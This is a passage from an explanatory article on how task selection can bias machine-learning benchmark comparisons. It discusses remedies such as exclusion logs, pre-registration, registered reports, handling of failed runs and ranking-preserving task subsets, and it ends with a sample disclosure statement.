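These steps can show that an omission favoured one model and by how much, but not why it happened. Sauer defines optimistic bias as a systematic difference from the conclusions neutral researchers would have reached, in the direction the original researchers hoped for. Showing this for a single paper would require several neutral teams to repeat the study, answering the same question and knowing each method as well as the original team did. Papers rarely state their question precisely enough for other teams to answer the same one.

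Medical reviewers often have firmer evidence, because researchers publish plans for many trials in advance. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* cites a 2004 study by An-Wen Chan and colleagues, who found that 62% of 82 trials had changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome. Benchmark papers seldom have such a plan, so readers usually have to reconstruct the step 1 pool themselves.

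In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their protocols or registry entries, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. Even with these plans to check against, the team was careful about what it alleged. If a trial's authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. For each of the 58 trials, it sent the journal a letter listing the discrepancies, without commenting on the authors' motives. It also published its working, which helped other people find two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had identified. The journals published only 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected every one.

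A benchmark finding can follow the same pattern. For the ten-task example, it might read:

The paper reports a lead of 4.1 points on seven tasks. The suites it cites contain ten tasks, and on all ten the lead is 0.8 points. The three missing tasks are the ones on which the baseline scores highest. Omitting them therefore increases the new model's lead by 3.3 points. The paper does not explain the omission, and we do not know the reason for it.

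If the new model's scores on the missing tasks aren't available, the finding should include the break-even score of 75.3 and a warning that the lead may be too high. If the paper gives a reason for leaving the tasks out, the finding should include that reason and whether the same rule would have removed any other tasks. "Biased in effect, cause unknown" is better wording than "cherry-picked", which implies an intent that the scores can't show.

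## Building and reporting a benchmark so that selection cannot favour one side

The people who build a benchmark know which tasks they considered and why they dropped some of them, so they can spare readers most of these checks. In order, they should:

1. Write the criteria for including tasks before running any model, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to suit a result.
2. Publish the candidate pool and a log of exclusions with reasons, so that readers don't have to reconstruct them.
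3. Choose tasks by features such as language, format and length, which are the same whichever models are in the comparison.
4. If they need scores to choose tasks, take the scores from models outside the comparison, and don't count those runs as results.
5. Report the full suite beside any filtered version, with a score for every task.

### Datasets as patients

Medical statisticians have compared benchmark studies to clinical trials, with datasets in place of patients and methods in place of treatments. Doctors who run a trial say in advance who can take part, then enrol everyone who meets the criteria until the trial reaches its planned size. By the same logic, a benchmark team would first say what kinds of dataset it wants, then use every one it can find.

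Researchers often give no such criteria. *Algorithm Performance Spaces for Strategic Dataset Selection* (Schulz, 2025) cites a review by Joeran Beel and colleagues of 41 papers from a 2023 conference on recommender systems. None of the papers gave a direct and detailed reason for its choice of datasets, and 18 explained the choice only by calling the datasets "benchmark" or "widely used".

A team may have good reasons to exclude datasets on which its new method is likely to do badly. For example, a method built for long documents may have no advantage on short ones. But the team should state that restriction in its selection criteria and limit its claim to long documents.

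Trials also need enough patients to detect the effect they are looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average lead at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark study needs roughly

number of datasets = 7.85 × (spread of the leads / average lead)²

If a method's lead over the baseline has a standard deviation of 7 points across datasets, detecting an average lead of 3 points takes about 43 datasets. Most comparison studies in one field with similar variation, the classification of patients by gene activity, used between 2 and 11 datasets.

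The spread of the leads should be estimated from the full pool of tasks. In the ten-task table, the spread is 6.0 points, so ten tasks can reliably detect only a lead of about 6 points, and confirming a lead of 0.8 points would take about 450 tasks. If the spread were estimated from the seven filtered tasks, where it is only 2.2 points, seven tasks would seem enough to detect a lead of about 3 points.

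Trial statisticians normally analyse every patient who enrolled, including those who stopped taking the drug. The equivalent for benchmarks is to keep a task in the results even if a model fails to finish it. Suppose the new model runs out of memory on task 1. If the team leaves that task out, the new model leads by 2.0 points on average across the other nine tasks. If the team instead records 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, the new model trails by 4.7 points on average across all ten.

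The rule for handling failed runs can decide which model wins, so the team should choose it beforehand. Counting a failure makes sense if the model caused it. If the task's own software is broken, removing the task for every model is fairer.

Blinding can also help. When a score is surprisingly low, someone has to decide whether to look for a bug. If a colleague has relabelled the models A and B, the person deciding won't know which model's score might rise.

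The analogy with clinical trials is limited because nobody keeps a register of all datasets from which to draw a fair sample, and researchers can split or merge datasets. Also, nobody knows how patients will respond when they join a trial, but a benchmark team may already know from published scores which tasks the baseline does best on.

The team can reduce this problem by recording which scores its members have seen, or by asking someone with no stake in the result to write the criteria. It can also have a computer apply the criteria. OpenML, a public platform for datasets and results, lets researchers retrieve all its datasets that meet given criteria.

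### Keeping an exclusion log

CONSORT, a reporting standard for clinical trials, calls for a flowchart showing how many patients left the study at each stage and why. A benchmark team could publish the same kind of chart for its candidate tasks.

A log of exclusions should also record whether whoever made each decision had seen any scores, since even honest researchers may look for faults mainly where a result is bad. The table shows how four exclusions from earlier sections might appear in such a log.

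| Excluded | Reason | Can others check the reason without model scores? | Scores seen before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, by Desai and colleagues | The instructions demanded one word, but some answers had two | Yes | Those of 53 models |
| Query Well-Formedness, from SuperGLUE | The gap between humans and BERT was too small | No | BERT's and humans' |
| LAMBADA, by T0's developers | Different format, overlap with GPT-3's training data, unexplained gap in scores | Partly | T0's and GPT-3's |
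| 23 SWE-bench Verified problems, by OpenAI | Solutions did not pass reliably on its systems | Only with access to those systems | Not published |

Excluding a task can be justified even if scores prompted the exclusion, as with bAbI. Readers can use the last column to decide which tasks to put back first when they test a result.

The log is most useful when published with the scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) asks benchmark operators to publish a single file with one row for each attempt by an agent (a model together with its scaffold) at a problem. Each row would list the agent, problem, outcome, model, scaffold and date. Evaluators already have this information, so publishing it takes almost no extra work, but Ndzomga found that most benchmarks release only totals or scatter the details across many files.

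### Choosing by features, and using scores safely

Selecting datasets by their features is imperfect because similar-looking datasets can produce very different results. Schulz describes a 2022 study by Jin Yao Chin and colleagues that sorted 51 recommender datasets into five groups by features such as size and density. The algorithms ranked in opposite orders on two datasets in the same group.

Schulz chooses datasets by how algorithms score on them. Each dataset is a point on a graph with one axis for each algorithm's score, and a researcher picks points that are far apart. Datasets on which every algorithm does well count as "solved problems". This method can produce a more varied suite, but it is selection on the outcome. If the baseline is one of the algorithms on the graph, leaving out the solved datasets also leaves out some of those on which the baseline does best.

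Builders who need scores to choose tasks should take them from several model families, because a close relative of the baseline would bring back much of the same bias. They should also use separate runs for choosing tasks and reporting results. With 200 questions per task, for example, a team can use 100 to choose the tasks and report results only on the other 100. Splitting the questions this way, like rerunning the baseline, removes the regression effect but not the composition effect.

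### Pre-registration and registered reports

Readers can trust criteria written in advance only if they can check the date. In pre-registration, researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public website that timestamps them, and later report any departures from the plan. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people use the term "preregistration" for plans with or without peer review.

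*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes that machine-learning researchers write two plans, one before training and one after training but before testing the model. The first plan states the research question, how they will build and filter the training and test data, and which metrics and baselines they will use. Before writing it, they may look at the data, for instance to find missing values, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome they want to predict.

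The team interviewed machine-learning researchers who had tried the template on an example problem. Several of them might have reported biased results without it. This is encouraging, but the study was small and qualitative, and it did not measure how much bias the plans prevented.

A plan for a benchmark comparison should also list the tasks, or the exact rule for choosing them, along with the model versions, the prompts, the method for combining scores and the rule for handling failures. The metric can matter as much as the tasks. Hofman and colleagues describe a study of social media in which a model could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would be shared at least ten times, because so few posts are shared that often. The model explained only about 35% of the variation when the goal was to predict the number of shares.

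A registered report adds peer review in two stages. Reviewers first judge the plan, and if they approve it, the journal or conference promises to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers later assess the finished paper. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that this makes negative results as likely to be published as positive ones, and that reviewers can correct a flawed design before anyone runs the experiment. Registered reports would therefore address selective publication, one possible reason new methods do better in their developers' papers than in later ones.

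Nature now accepts registered reports in every field it publishes. It reviews plans before researchers collect new data or access existing data. Many benchmark teams could not meet that condition because they have already seen the baseline's public scores. They could still register their plan if they stated which scores they knew.

A team can change its plan if the final paper describes the changes. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) requires authors to report every deviation and expects few. Suppose a team registers the ten tasks and then loses its licence for task 6. It should explain this and report the lead on the other nine, which is still 0.8 points. If the team instead drops task 1 after seeing the results, it should report the planned ten-task lead first and give the nine-task lead of 2.0 points as an additional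 analysis.

Researchers don't always declare such changes. A PLOS blog post describes a study by Claesen that compared published papers with their pre-registered plans. Fourteen papers included unplanned analyses, and only three of them disclosed this. Five left out some planned results, and only two of those disclosed it. Pre-registration therefore does little unless someone compares the paper with the plan, as Goldacre and colleagues did for medical trials.

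Machine-learning venues have mostly tried pre-registration in workshops. The first was a small trial at a computer-vision conference, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019). Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, then organised a pilot at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers judged proposals that contained no results. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains the 23 finished papers.

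The workshop ran again in 2021 and accepted ten proposals. In NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers called the 2020 pilot successful and said several people had asked them to repeat it. According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, reviewers of the final papers would check for a good-faith attempt to complete the planned experiments. These reports show that some researchers were willing to work this way, but not that their results were less biased than usual.

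Software engineering has gone further. Since 2019, conferences have reviewed study plans and the journal Empirical Software Engineering has reviewed the finished papers, according to the journal's *Registered Reports*. One of those conferences, ICSME, continued its track this year, according to its *Call for Registrations*. In research on search engines and similar systems, *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommended a trial in which reviewers judge papers without seeing the results.

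Registered reports take more work, few journals accept them, and they don't suit every kind of research. Commercial developers may also be unwilling to reveal a model before its release. Ordinary pre-registration is easier for them because the main websites let authors keep a dated plan private until they are ready to publish it, as Hofman and colleagues note.

Outside researchers can also rerun a comparison with the missing tasks restored, and they now have a prominent place to publish the results. The 2026 NeurIPS conference has an official track for studies that try to reproduce earlier results, described in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*.

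### Small suites that preserve rankings

Running every task on every model can be expensive. For seven of the benchmarks in Ndzomga's study, testing a typical agent costs about $800 in fees, and the most expensive run on just one of them cost $2,829. Several studies from 2026 therefore look for small subsets of tasks that rank models in nearly the same order as the full suite. Only some of these studies use scores to choose the subset.

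Gusev and Zaytsev choose datasets using only each dataset's features. Their "farthest-first" method turns each dataset into a list of numbers, such as its size and the typical shape of its curves. It starts with the dataset least like the average, then repeatedly adds the one least like any dataset already chosen. In one version, the numbers are the scores of four very simple models that are not in the comparison.

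The rank correlation of 0.95 from five of 112 datasets was the best reported result. The table gives more typical figures for reaching a correlation of 0.90. For the cautious figures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach 0.90, not just the average.

| Field | Datasets needed on average | Datasets needed, cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Time series classification | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 5 or 6 | 12 |
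| Recommender systems | 15 | More than 20 |

Choosing datasets by their features works when datasets with similar features also rank models similarly. In a simulation where the features were mostly noise, the method was hardly better than random choice. This may be why it helped so little with recommender systems.

On the language tasks, one version of farthest-first had the highest rank correlation with the full suite but was poor at finding the winner. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when a subset places the true winner nearer the top, averaged about 0.44, compared with 0.64 for random subsets. A claim that a new model beats the strongest baseline depends on the top of the ranking.

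*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses the scores of earlier models to choose whole benchmarks. Its recommended method looks for a few benchmarks such that every other benchmark correlates strongly with at least one of them. It adds benchmarks one at a time, each time taking the one that most increases the sum of these correlations. Evaluators then run a new model on the chosen benchmarks and predict its scores on the rest.

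Five of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen this way, explained about 92% of the variation in new models' scores on the rest, only slightly more than the 89% explained by five random subjects. No method was significantly better than random choice on a table with most of its scores missing. The selection method used here also did no better than random choice at predicting scores on types of task that were absent during selection.

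These predictions rely on a new model having the usual pattern of strengths. If a baseline is unusually good at three tasks, the predictions for those tasks will be too low. Smola suggests making some benchmarks mandatory and running the full set from time to time.

Ndzomga's method selects individual problems within a benchmark, keeping those that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. The information a problem gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. That information is greatest when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when every agent passes or every agent fails.

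This rule removed between 44% and 70% of the problems in seven benchmarks. It kept a rank correlation of about 0.9 or higher in each, even for newer agents and those using a different scaffold. To keep the test fair, Ndzomga never used an agent's own results to choose the problems for ranking it. The table compares the rule with other ways of choosing the same number of problems.

| Problems kept | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
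|---|---|
| Middle difficulty (30–70%) | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Equal numbers from each level of difficulty | 0.88 |
| Best at predicting earlier agents' scores | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

The result for the hardest problems is a warning for anyone who builds a "hard" suite.

The middle-difficulty rule failed on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, because only four of its 65 problems fell in the range. Operators also need full results from at least five to ten agents before they can apply the rule, and a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen problems out of date. The reduced suite preserves rankings much better than absolute scores, so Ndzomga advises operators not to report raw scores from it.

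Keeping only problems of middle difficulty is itself selection on the outcome. If a team applied the 30–70% rule to the ten-task table using only the baseline's scores, it would keep tasks 4 to 10, the same seven that raise the lead from 0.8 points to 4.1. If it used the average of both models' scores, it would also drop task 4, and the lead would rise to 4.5, with the same model still ahead.

Ndzomga's version is safer because it uses the results of many agents and drops both the easiest and the hardest problems. Dropping the easiest tends to hurt the models that supplied the scores and dropping the hardest tends to help them, so the effects roughly cancel if similar numbers of each are dropped. As models improve, more problems rise above 70%, and the rule removes more of those models' best results. On several of Ndzomga's benchmarks, however, most of the discarded problems were very hard,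 so a new agent that solved them would get no credit.

These subsets are useful for keeping a large leaderboard up to date, but less suitable for showing that a new model beats a strong baseline, where the margin may be small and only two models need testing. Researchers can make that comparison with less testing by keeping all the tasks and drawing a random sample of questions from each. With 100 questions from each of the ten tasks, each model's average would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Smola found that carefully chosen whole benchmarks predict a model's full set of scores better than random questions do when the total is at least 800 questions. But random questions from every task can't systematically favour either model.

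### When a suite becomes too easy

Full suites also saturate as models improve, as GLUE did. This is a good reason to report a harder subset, but not to omit the full result.

Keeping saturated tasks in a benchmark also takes little compute. A score near 98% varies much less by chance than one near 50%, so measuring it equally precisely takes about a thirteenth as many questions. Evaluators can run a small sample of an old task to check that a new model hasn't become worse at it.

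If builders retire a task, all the compared models should already score near the top on it. Task 1 in the ten-task table doesn't qualify, because the baseline scores 90 but the new model scores only 80 and still has plenty of room to improve. Retiring a task only when both models score above 95 limits the bias, because neither can lead by more than five points on a retired task. Builders should announce the rule and the retirement date in advance, and choose new tasks by the original criteria so that the mix of skills stays similar.

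### A model disclosure statement

A team that wanted to report the seven harder tasks in the ten-task example could do so fairly with a short statement like this:

We ran both models on all ten tasks we considered. We fixed the list, the metric and the prompts before running the new model, but we had already seen the baseline's published scores. Over the ten tasks, the new model averages 64.8 and the baseline 64.0. The lead of 0.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to 5.1, so we can't tell which model is better overall. The new model leads by 4.1 points on the seven tasks where the baseline scores below 80, which we report separately because they leave more room for progress. Choosing these tasks by the baseline's scores increases the new model's lead, so the 4.1 points are not an estimate of its lead on other tasks. The appendix gives both models' scores on every task.
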